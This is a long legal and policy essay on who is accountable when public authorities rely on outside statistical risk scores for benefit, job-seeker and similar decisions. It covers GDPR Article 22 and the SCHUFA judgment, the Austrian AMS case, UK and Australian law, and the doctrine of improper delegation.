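# Who answers for an AI risk score that shapes an official's decision

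## How an outside score enters an official's decision

Public authorities in many countries use statistical models to help decide whose benefit claim needs extra proof, whose visa application deserves a closer look, and who may leave custody before trial. Such a model compares what the authority knows about a person with records of past cases and produces a number, a risk band or a place in a ranking. This output is an intermediate score because an official reads it and then makes the decision.

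Often a company, foundation or research group outside the official's organisation (the maker) built the model, and the public body with the legal power to decide (the authority) bought it or took it over. If the decision is wrong, the official can blame the score, the authority can say it relied on the maker's expertise, and the maker can say the official was free to disagree. Courts have long had rules for public decisions that go wrong, but those rules developed around people who made their own assessments or had colleagues make them.

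A 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that AI was not yet widely used across government bodies, but 70% were piloting it or planning to. Sales (2025) cited the survey in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers.

### From the statute to the official's screen

Housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes in Britain pay their rent, is an example that can be traced from start to finish. Local councils run it under national rules and rely on regulation 86 of the Housing Benefit Regulations to verify what claimants tell them. Parliament and ministers therefore control who holds the power and what it is for, but they cannot foresee which tools councils will later use to exercise it. Sales, who sits on the UK Supreme Court, observes that legislators very often gave no thought to automation, even when passing modern statutes.

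Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) describes a scheme in which software labels each new claim low, medium or high risk in real time, and high-risk claimants must supply more evidence. The council has used the scheme since November 2017, though it is not required to. Without it, the council would demand full evidence from everybody, so many claimants benefit. An audit committee approves the policy once a year.

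The council thus controls whether to use the tool and what each band triggers, but it has less information about the model. The report to the committee explains that the model is based on historical local authority data, that its performance held up across a number of authorities, and that age is the only legally protected characteristic it uses, but the report gives no error rate. Officers monitor each month how many claims fall into each band and how much fraud and error they find there. This is useful but partly circular, because the high band gets the hardest checks, so officers would find more fraud and error there even if the sorting were poor. A council also cannot keep using a tool if the supplier withdraws it. Gedling Borough Council (2021) cancelled its own policy after TransUnion, the credit reference agency that supplied the software, gave notice that the service was no longer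 profitable.

The maker chooses the data and the outcome to predict. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by a group that campaigns against such tools, lists some of the factors in a model from the data firm Xantura: council tax band, number of children, whether the claimant has a partner, gender, age, postcode profile, sick pay and earlier claims. The maker sets the weights and keeps them secret. The score measures how closely a claim resembles past fraudulent ones, which in practice must mean the ones that were caught. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry in charge of benefits, has a separate model that predicts a change of circumstances, which can be innocent. An official who reads "high risk" from either model could take it as a suspicion of fraud. The maker never meets the claimant, and learns what officials do with the risk rating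 only if the authority reports back.

Someone also has to set the cut-off, the score above or below which a case gets different treatment, and this need not be the maker or the authority. According to Cherwell's report, DWP expects about 55% of cases to be low risk, 25% medium and 20% high. If a maker tunes the bands to figures like these, the figures determine, before anyone has opened a claim, how many people will face the hardest checks. Whoever sets the cut-off controls the workload and the mix of errors without seeing any individual case.

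When the benefits officer opens the file, they have information the model lacks: the documents, the claimant's own explanation, and facts that no form records. The officer does not see the model's weights, the reason for the cut-off, or the mistakes missed in low-risk claims because those claims were only lightly checked, and claimants never learn their score. According to Big Brother Watch, council officers can raise a score in some circumstances but cannot lower one that looks wrong. They can therefore override the score, meaning depart from what it suggests, only by treating a claim as higher risk.

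### Scores, rankings, recommendations and decisions

People use "score", "ranking", "recommendation" and "decision" loosely, but much of the later legal argument depends on the differences between them. A score is an estimate about one person on some scale. A ranking puts people in order, so a claimant can move up because others above her have left the list, even if nothing in her own life has changed. A recommendation adds an action, such as "review this claim", which requires someone to have chosen a cut-off and what should happen beyond it. In a decision, the authority uses a legal power to change the person's position by granting, suspending or ending the benefit.

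How much a score influences an official depends largely on the instructions that come with it. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020) announced a monthly file that would rank each council's live claims from high to low risk and mark the 400,000 highest-scoring cases nationally. Big Brother Watch reports that councils had very little discretion over whom to review, so most people whose claims were marked faced a review. The ranking is closer to a sorting aid in DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026). The file still includes a risk score for every live claim, but councils need not follow its order, should use local knowledge, and receive money to review all their standard pension-age cases, apart from one small category.

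*The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024), a comparative study of immigration systems by a lawyer who represents migrants, proposes replacing "automated decision-making" with "automated recommendation-making", and "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making". Her reason is that people take part at every stage and oversight should reach all of them. "Chain of decision-making" fits the housing benefit case well, but "automated recommendation-making" fits less neatly, because a score is not a recommendation until someone sets the cut-off.

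### A thousand claimants

An invented example shows the effect of the cut-off. Suppose an authority pays a benefit to 1,000 people and has overpaid 100 of them. It buys a tool that scores all 1,000 and flags those above a cut-off for review. The maker offers two settings for the cut-off.

| | Looser cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid and flagged | 70 | 50 |
| Overpaid and missed | 30 | 50 |
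| Correctly paid but flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Correctly paid and left alone | 720 | 855 |
| Total flags | 250 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 53% |

Both settings do better than a reviewer picking files at random, who would find an overpayment in 10% of them. The stricter setting has a higher share of correct flags, but it misses half of the overpayments. Overall accuracy is 79% for the looser setting and 90.5% for the stricter one. A maker might well advertise this figure, but it is little help, because a tool that flagged nobody would reach 90%.

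Moving from the stricter to the looser setting adds 155 flags, of which 20 catch overpayments and 135 fall on people whose payments were correct. The looser setting is better only if catching one overpayment matters more than 6.75 times (135 ÷ 20) as much as sparing one person a needless review. DWP pays councils an average of £30.13 for a full case review in 2026–27. At that rate, the extra reviews would cost about £4,670, or £234 for each additional overpayment found, excluding the burden on the 135 people wrongly flagged.

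Statistics cannot determine what *v* and *c* should be. A phone call does little harm, but a demand for documents within a month does much more, especially when those who miss the deadline have their rent money suspended. Choosing the cut-off means weighing these harms against the public money at stake. This is a policy choice that somebody has usually made before the official sees any files.

The official sees the same flag under both settings, though it is wrong nearly three times in four under one and right slightly more than half the time under the other. An official who does not know which setting applies cannot know how much weight the flag deserves. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, is a separate problem. Figures from a trial may not help either. Big Brother Watch reports that 68% of high-risk claims in DWP's pilot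 involved an overpayment, but only 34% of full reviews in live use led to any change in payment. The two measures are not identical, but the gap is wide enough that an official who relied on the pilot would have trusted the flag far too much.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Who should answer for the choice of cut-off, or for one of the 180 needless reviews, depends on what "answer for" means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not by itself lead any particular forum to scrutinise it. Control is broader than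 accountability, since it also includes orders and incentives that steer conduct beforehand.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, even if no forum exists to assign it. Legal liability is exposure to damages or a penalty that a court can enforce. Moral responsibility, legal liability and accountability don't always occur together. An analyst at the score's maker who knows that the training records are unreliable and keeps quiet is morally responsible, but may not owe anyone outside the firm an explanation. An ombudsman can call an authority to account without having the power to fine it. An authority can be liable for an error to which no single employee contributed much.

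By Bovens's test, the official is accountable to a manager, and the authority is accountable to courts, auditors and elected members. The maker of the score is accountable to the authority as far as the contract requires, but usually not to the flagged claimant, even though the maker's choices helped bring about the review.

### Many hands and one signature

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. Thompson preferred to judge each person's own part by two tests, which he details in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome,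 and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

One woman among the 180 was being paid correctly when the looser cut-off flagged her. An officer then misread her papers and signed the order that stopped her benefit. The officer is plainly a cause, and so is the manager who chose the looser cut-off, because the stricter one would have left 135 of the 180 alone.

The officer did not know how often flags were wrong. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so the officer's responsibility depends on whether someone in that post should have asked. A savings target limited the manager's options, which on Thompson's account narrows what the manager is responsible for but does not remove all responsibility. The maker's sales director says that a competitor would have sold the council much the same thing. Thompson rejects this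 excuse altogether, because it would also excuse every possible substitute, leaving nobody responsible.

A signature identifies only the last person who contributed to the decision. It gives the reviewing body someone to question, but the officer who signed cannot explain or justify important earlier choices, such as the score's weights and cut-off. Thompson warns that when institutions insist on holding an individual responsible anyway, they either punish people who could not have prevented the harm or let someone "take responsibility" without consequences.

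Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond to the problem of many hands. It can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any one member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. He finds the last the most morally adequate, but it also takes the most work. Courts often hold the organisation responsible instead, which spares them from working out who did what. This works tolerably within a single body, but when the score comes from outside, it holds the authority responsible and leaves the maker's part unexamined.

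Thompson's remedy is to name people in advance who must oversee the design of the process and correct its faults. For the thousand claimants, a named person would answer for the cut-off. Such overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but Thompson concedes that these conflict, because those who know a system best tend to depend on the people who run it. The conflict is worse with a bought model, because the seller has much of the knowledge.

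### What a court can review

The court comes last in the chain, and only if somebody sues the authority. It mainly uses judicial review, which checks whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. A judge reviewing the stopped benefit looks for a legal fault in how the authority reached its decision. The judge will not normally work out whether the woman was overpaid, and will not choose between the two cut-offs.

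Sales sets out the faults that English law recognises, and many other legal systems recognise similar ones. The authority may have exceeded its legal power, followed an unfair procedure, or reached a result that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached; in some cases the court also asks whether the decision was proportionate. More specific duties fall under these headings. The authority must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and must use the power for its proper purpose. It must not let someone without the legal power take the decision (improper delegation), or apply a rule so rigidly that it ignores the individual case (fettered discretion). A claimant who wins usually gets the decision set aside and made again, possibly with the same result.

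Judges reviewing an official's decision ordinarily work from written evidence and hear no witnesses. They seldom admit experts and do not routinely order the parties to hand over documents. Instead they rely on the duty of candour, which requires the authority to explain fully all the relevant facts. But the authority cannot explain facts it does not know, such as model weights it never had. Sales points out that a model may be opaque because its owner is protecting intellectual property, because the reader cannot follow code, or because the model is too complex for anyone to follow. Sales therefore expects that claimants may need disclosure of the code itself, with access limited to a few people where it is commercially sensitive, and that courts may have to hear experts under cross-examination, which would be slow and costly.

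The claimant must first identify a decision that the court can review. In the benefit case, the stopped payment is an obvious candidate, but it is much less clear whether the court could also review the flag that led to it.

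## When the score itself counts as the decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies and public bodies use personal data, a risk score can itself be the decision, even though an official acts after it. Unlike judicial review, the GDPR binds private companies as well as authorities, and it covers the handling of personal data from the start, so it can apply to a score before any official has opened the file.

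### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. A risk score for a benefit claimant fits this definition.

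The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency whose scores were in dispute. The court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, and when a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits office will usually need an authorising law, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent freely. The safeguards must at least let people give their side, have a human step in, and contest the outcome. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

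Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that an authority cannot escape the article by having an official click "approve" on every decision. For human involvement to be meaningful, they said, the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This test deals with officials who approve carelessly, but leaves open whether the score could be a decision before any official sees it.

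### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders a score, such as the estimated probability that a person will repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. The company gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

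The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The Court of Justice said it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

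The court thus asked whether a person took part in producing the score rather than, as one would expect, in refusing the loan. When a statistical model produces the score, the answer is nearly always no. The loan officer's behaviour still matters, but only as evidence of how much the score affects the applicant.

How strongly a lender must draw on the score remains unclear. The court also spoke of a "determining role", but the only fact it had was that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that refused 95% of applicants with poor scores would surely meet the test, but the judgment doesn't settle whether 70% would be enough.

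### Why a score is more than preparation

SCHUFA argued that its score only prepares a decision that somebody else takes. Makers of public-sector scores use the same defence. The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's defence with an argument that can be set out in six steps.

1. Article 22 exists to protect people from the particular risks of automated evaluation, including errors and discrimination.
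2. A "decision" is any act that significantly affects a person, whether or not it changes the person's legal position.
3. A score significantly affects a person if the body that receives it draws strongly on it.
4. The maker produces the score automatically.
5. If only the recipient's final act could be a decision, the maker would escape Article 22. The person could then get no explanation from the maker, which would not owe one, or from the recipient, which generally would not have the information.
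6. A reading that leaves people without protection in this way defeats the purpose of Article 22.

Therefore the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient draws strongly on it.

OQ faced a gap in protection because SCHUFA would not disclose its weights and banks do not normally know them. British councils that buy risk scores for housing benefit are in much the same position as the banks.

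The court could also have closed the gap by treating a bank's near-automatic refusal as the automated decision and expecting the bank to get the necessary information from SCHUFA. Banks are large customers and could require this in their contracts. The court's solution has the practical advantage of putting the duty to explain on the company that already has the information. A small council dealing with a large supplier would probably get little from a contract clause, so I think the court's solution suits public authorities better.

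### Judging a maker by its customer's conduct

The argument assumes that what a customer does with a score determines what the maker did by calculating it, and makers have good reason to object. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below a cut-off, while the other reads the score alongside payslips and often lends despite a low score. On this view, SCHUFA has taken a prohibited decision in the first case and only supplied information in the second, although it did the same thing both times. It may not know which bank is which, and a bank can change its practice without telling anyone. People should be able to tell whether an act is lawful when they do it, and the maker could not tell that when it calculated the score.

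One reply is that makers usually know more than this. They market a score for a purpose, often suggest the cut-off, and can ask customers how they use the score. Thompson's test for individuals, under which ignorance excuses only when it is not negligent, fits here too. Another reply is that Article 22 mainly requires a legal basis and safeguards, which a maker can arrange in advance for all its customers without anyone having to blame it for what a bank did. Fines are different, but two days before SCHUFA the same court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* that a regulator can fine a company under the GDPR only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

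These replies work well for a maker with a few customers who use the score in similar ways, but less well for one with hundreds of customers and little contact with them.

SCHUFA also does not cover every maker of a score, because Article 22 binds the "controller", the body that determines why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA was a controller because it ran its own database and calculated the scores itself. A firm that sells software to a council, which then runs it on its own claimants' data, is often not a controller. In that case the score may still be a decision, but it is the council's, and Article 22 does not bind the firm that chose the weights.

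### The Austrian job-seeker score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, was responsible for both its score and the advisers who used it, so there was no outside maker to object to being judged by how a customer used the score. The outcome of the case depended on how much the advisers themselves decided.

The AMS began developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016. According to Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the model estimated how likely a job-seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten kinds of data: age group, gender, group of countries of origin, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market, and length of registration with the AMS. It did not take into account motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

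The score placed each person in a group with high, medium or low job prospects. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) says the aim was to concentrate help on the middle group, where it was likely to make the most difference. According to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a report by the marketing news site PPC Land, people with high prospects got help with finding a job quickly, and those in the middle group could get intensive support of every kind. The report says people with low prospects could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. Someone wrongly given a low score could therefore miss a course that might have led to a job.

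In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the AMS from using the system from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The system was due to become compulsory for advisers that month. The authority argued that profiling produces new information about people and that a statute must expressly allow it. It also saw a breach of Article 22. Internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but the authority considered them non-binding and thought some advisers might rely on the score alone.

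The Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the authority, lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines did bind AMS staff. The data protection authority had warned that shorter interviews would lead advisers to adopt scores routinely. The court replied that this concerned possible misuse of the system, not whether the system was lawful. On this view, an authority could satisfy Article 22 by writing good instructions, regardless of what its staff then did.

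### What the higher court wanted to know

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and overturned this ruling two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed that the AMS could lawfully process the data in general. But it held that an adviser's final say does not stop a score from being an automated decision, since the bank in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely solely on the score, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive.

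The Austrian court extended SCHUFA to a case where one of that judgment's main reasons was weaker. The Court of Justice had worried that, with three parties involved, the maker of a score would hold information that its recipient lacked. The AMS had both the information and the power to decide, and could have explained the score to job-seekers itself. The remaining danger was that the calculation and the decision would be separated only formally, and the Austrian court thought this was enough for the test to apply.

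The court did not classify AMAS as an automated decision, although Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the judgment that way. Because the lower court had not established how advisers used the score, the court left the question open and sent the case back for findings on which other factors advisers considered, to what extent, and by what procedure. The findings mattered because the court saw nothing in the Labour Market Service Act that would authorise AMAS as an automated decision.

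### Rules on paper and observed practice

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after applying the SCHUFA test. It found the advisers' role "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The table lists the safeguards the court relied on, as PPC Land reports them, and sorts them by what they can prove.

| Safeguard | Rule on paper or observed practice? |
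|---|---|
| A personal interview before every assessment | Rule; the court also found as a fact that the interview always came first |
| Discussing the score with the job-seeker and recording any disagreement | Rule |
| The power, and sometimes the duty, to depart from the score | Rule; PPC Land gives no figure for how often advisers did so |
| Training in making an independent assessment | Practice, in that the AMS held the training; its effect on advisers is a separate matter |
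| Software that could not overwrite an adviser's correction | Technical feature, which protects overrides but does not show that any took place |
| An explanation of each classification, and a representative in each regional office who could check doubtful scores | Arrangements available to advisers; PPC Land gives no figure for their use |
| Monitoring of how often advisers changed scores | A system for observing practice; PPC Land reports no results from it |
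| An ombudsperson in each office for complaints | Arrangement available to job-seekers; PPC Land gives no number of complaints |

Some of these measures are better than the usual assurance that "a human makes the final decision". Advisers met the person, knew what the model left out, and could make a correction that lasted. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation from a German e-government network, adds that advisers were to treat the score as a second opinion. Big Brother Watch describes council officers who had much less freedom, because they could raise a claimant's risk score but never lower it.

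Still, most of the list concerns what advisers could or should do. The court found "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. This was largely a prediction, because advisers had used AMAS only in a voluntary pilot that started at the end of 2018, and compulsory use never began. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires the body using the data to be able to show that it complies. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court considered the AMS's precautions sufficient.

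The monitoring data could have settled much of this. It would have been good evidence that advisers in the pilot were deciding if they had changed one score in five, mostly because of information the model could not have. If they had changed one in 200, the court would have needed to ask why. The higher court had wanted to know how much other factors counted, which a list of permitted factors does not show.

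The victory was of little use to the AMS. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had to delete all the AMAS data in 2020 and that the project has ended permanently. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by an EU agency that studies working conditions, nevertheless presents the ruling as support for continued use. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

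### The United Kingdom's all-or-nothing safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

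UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, whereas EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies. Article 22B of the UK law still prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. AMAS used health data, so a British version would have come under this prohibition if its advisers' role had been a formality. For other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the authority to tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and challenge it, and provide human intervention on request.

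None of the four safeguards applies if human involvement is meaningful, because an official who really considers the case already provides much of what the safeguards are for. But officials can rely on a score to varying degrees, while the safeguards apply either in full or not at all. An official who gives the score 80% of the weight may be meaningfully involved, in which case the claimant gets none of the four. To show that the official merely followed the score, claimants need to know about the score and how the official used it, but Article 22C gives them information only if human involvement was not meaningful. They would have to rely on general rights of access to their data, or on disclosure in court.

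A claimant could argue, as OQ did, that the score is a separate decision in which no human took part. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it. The new wording also makes the claimant's argument harder, because it focuses on the person who takes the decision. *When is a decision automated?* criticises the EU's definitions for failing to cover systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them. The criticism applies more strongly to the UK, where all the safeguards depend on this distinction.

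### Australia's requirement of a mental process

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a letter from the tax office contained a decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest. An officer entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, stated to include the interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it and that the letter had been sent by mistake.

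Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision normally requires both a conclusion that an official reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, now that computers can produce some decisions without human thought, and that people must be able to rely on what an authority tells them.

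*Pintarich* concerned a template letter, not a predictive score, but its reasoning leads to almost the opposite result from SCHUFA. The Court of Justice focused on how the output affected OQ and treated the absence of human thought as a reason to protect her. For the Australian majority, which focused on the official's mental process, that absence meant there was no decision at all. This reasoning can help an authority disown its own system's output. It also makes it harder for people to seek judicial review, because Australia's main judicial review statute generally requires a decision.

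### The thousand claimants under each law

In the invented example, an authority pays benefits to 1,000 people, and the looser cut-off flags 250 of them, 70 correctly and 180 wrongly. One of the 180 is the woman whose benefit an officer stopped after misreading her papers. Two steps in her case could count as decisions, the flag that selected her for review and the order that stopped her payments.

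Under EU law, the flag could well count as the decision if officers review everyone above the cut-off and nobody below it, since the score then determines who faces a review. The review must also affect people significantly. A short phone call probably does not, but a demand for documents within a month, with rent money at risk, may well. If it does, the authority needs a law that authorises the scoring and provides safeguards for all 250 people. The same would hold for the 95 people flagged under the stricter cut-off, because Article 22 applies whether or not a score is accurate.

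The order to stop payments is different because careful officers would make it only in the 70 of 250 flagged cases where they found an overpayment. That is 28%, far from "almost all". If officers stopped payments in 240 cases, or 96%, the score would look decisive, and at least 170 people would have lost money they were entitled to.

But how often officials agree with a score can mislead. If 96% of a tool's flags were correct, careful officers would also act on about 96% of them. A better measure is how many of the wrongly flagged people officers clear. With the looser cut-off, careful officers would clear all 180, while officers who stopped 240 payments could have cleared no more than ten. The woman's officer did read her papers and made a human mistake, so Article 22 may help her challenge the flag but probably not the order.

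In the UK, the same officer's reading of her papers would probably count as meaningful involvement, even though the officer misread them. The four safeguards would then not apply to the order. Because no official took part in flagging her, she could claim the safeguards for the flag if she persuaded a court that selecting her for review was a significant decision and not just a step towards the officer's decision. She could still bring an ordinary benefit appeal and seek judicial review.

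Under *Pintarich*, the order is a decision because the officer reached a conclusion, however mistaken, and communicated it, but the flag is not one because nobody thought about her before the software produced it. If the software had also sent the letter stopping her payments, the majority's reasoning would suggest that nobody had decided anything. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 avoids this result by treating a computer's decision under Australian social security law as the decision of the department's Secretary. She could therefore challenge the stopped payments, but the statute would probably not turn the flag into a decision.

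## Improper delegation: when reliance on a score gives the decision away

A claimant who cannot persuade a court that a score was itself a decision can argue instead that the official only signed a decision made by the score's maker. In English law that would be improper delegation, which makes a decision unlawful even if it was sensible.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) traces the rule against improper delegation to respect for Parliament's choice of who should hold a power. The chosen body should also stay answerable for how it uses the power, and the public should be able to tell who that body is. Sometimes the choice of decision-maker protects people directly. In *Bourgass* (2015), prison rules required the minister's authority to segregate a prisoner for more than 72 hours. The UK Supreme Court held that the minister could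 not leave that decision to prison governors, because the requirement existed as a check on them.

An improperly delegated decision can be a nullity, meaning that it never had any legal effect. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the London dock board had a statutory power to discipline dockers but let a port manager use it to suspend some workers. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions were a nullity and that the board could not validate them by approving them afterwards. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), the House of Lords held that a docker's dismissal was also a nullity, because the board had left the decision to a disciplinary committee, and that he was entitled to damages.

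In both dock cases, someone without the power to make the decision clearly made it. With a risk score, the right official usually signs the decision, so the claimant has to show that the official had in fact given it away by relying on the score.

### A private board's film certificates

British film censorship is the closest old parallel to an outside score, because councils relied on ratings from a private body that had no legal power over cinemas. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v. Greater London Council, Ex parte Blackburn and Another* (1976) sets out the history. The Cinematograph Act 1909 let county councils license cinemas on conditions they chose. Parliament had safety in mind, but the wording was broad, and councils soon used it to control what people could watch. From 1912 they could use ratings from the British Board of Film Censors, an unofficial body that the film trade paid for.

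In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a condition in a council's cinema licence barred any film that the British Board of Film Censors had not certified. The High Court held that the condition was beyond the council's powers. The Kinematograph Year Book (1935), a trade handbook, explained that the condition replaced the licensing committee with another body whose "ipse dixit", or bare word, settled what a cinema might show.

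One of the judges, Mr Justice Sankey, suggested that the council could instead lawfully bar uncertified films unless its own committee expressly agreed to them. The government followed this suggestion that November, when the Home Secretary told the Commons that the board had no statutory powers but that councils could still refer to its approval in their licence conditions (Hansard, 1921). In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the High Court upheld a condition of the kind Sankey had proposed.

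Under either condition, a cinema could show a certified film without asking the council. The conditions differed only when a cinema wanted to show an uncertified film, which nobody at the council could approve under the condition in *Ellis*.

A council could satisfy *Mills* without using its power much. By 1976 the Greater London Council could also ban a certified film, but it acknowledged it had never done so. The year before, the board had examined 417 feature films and passed 400 of them, plus another five after cuts. Raymond Blackburn, who was campaigning against pornographic films, argued that the council had in effect given its powers away. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the council had kept the power to overrule the board. Lord Denning said the council had to review a film itself if the exhibitor or any member of the public raised it. Otherwise, its silence about a certified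 film counted as permission.

The council also sometimes approved films that the board had refused. One was *More About the Language of Love*, and a jury took 20 minutes to convict its exhibitors of showing an indecent film. The council had applied the wrong legal test, while the council's lawyer said that the board always applied the right one. The rule against delegation keeps the decision with the proper body, even though that body may be worse at making it than the outsider.

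A councillor who doubted a film's certificate could watch the film. Similarly, a benefits officer who doubts a risk score can examine the claim itself, even though the model's weights are secret and the officer cannot recalculate the score. The power to overrule a score on an individual claim can therefore be useful even if the officer doesn't understand how the model works, but it is much less useful if the officer has no time to read the file.

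### Where advice becomes dictation

Public bodies may take advice, even from people who know far more than they do, but they may not let the adviser make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of not releasing certain land for mineral working if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The High Court accepted that he could have a policy and ask for a colleague's views. But this policy made the objection the only consideration that counted, so the court held that he had "inhibited himself from exercising a proper discretion".

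The case suggests a practical test, which is whether any other fact could change the decision if the advice stayed the same. Once the Minister of Agriculture had objected, nothing could. The housing minister was free to decide either way if there was no objection, but the policy was still improper delegation because an objection always determined the result.

This matters for the housing benefit scheme that Big Brother Watch described, in which council officers could raise a claimant's risk score but not lower it. A high score would mean the claimant had to produce extra evidence, whatever the officer knew about the case. The council would still decide whether to pay the benefit, so a court might regard the demand for evidence as too minor to matter. But on that demand, the scheme looks more like *Lavender* than *Mills*. It may also be challenged as a fettered discretion, a separate fault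 that concerns how rigid a rule is, whoever wrote it.

In *New College London* (2013), by contrast, the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Home Office had delegated its power over visas. Butler considers the case a close parallel to scoring tools. A foreign student applying for a visa needed a certificate from a college confirming a place on a course. The college used its own judgment in awarding the place, and an immigration officer could not easily repeat that judgment. But officials kept "the last word" and refused a significant number of applicants who had certificates, so a certificate was only strong evidence.

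Refusals helped the Home Office in that case, but the lack of a single ban did not count against the Greater London Council. Overrides can therefore help an authority show that it kept the decision, but their absence does not prove that it gave the decision away. In SCHUFA, by contrast, a similar lack of overrides made the score itself a decision. A score that officials nearly always follow could therefore be an automated decision under EU law without being an improper delegation under English law.

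Sales would require more of officials than *Mills* did. In the 2025 lecture, he said that using an automated aid could be lawful if the official meets much the same conditions as EU regulators set in 2018 for meaningful human involvement. Those conditions include considering all the relevant data. In *Blackburn*, the Greater London Council had the authority to ban a certified film, but nobody there had considered most of the films that London cinemas showed. Sales gave his view in a lecture, so *Blackburn*, as a judgment, remains the stronger authority. Whether an official gave a case any real thought is a matter of proof, and courts deal with it under the heading of rubber-stamping.

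### Officials who act as the minister

The rule against delegation would paralyse a government department if applied literally, because statutes give thousands of powers to ministers by title. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an assistant secretary in the civil service signed a wartime requisition order, and the Court of Appeal upheld it. Lord Greene said that ministers had too many functions to attend to them all in person, and that officials could act in the minister's name because the minister answered to Parliament for what those officials did.

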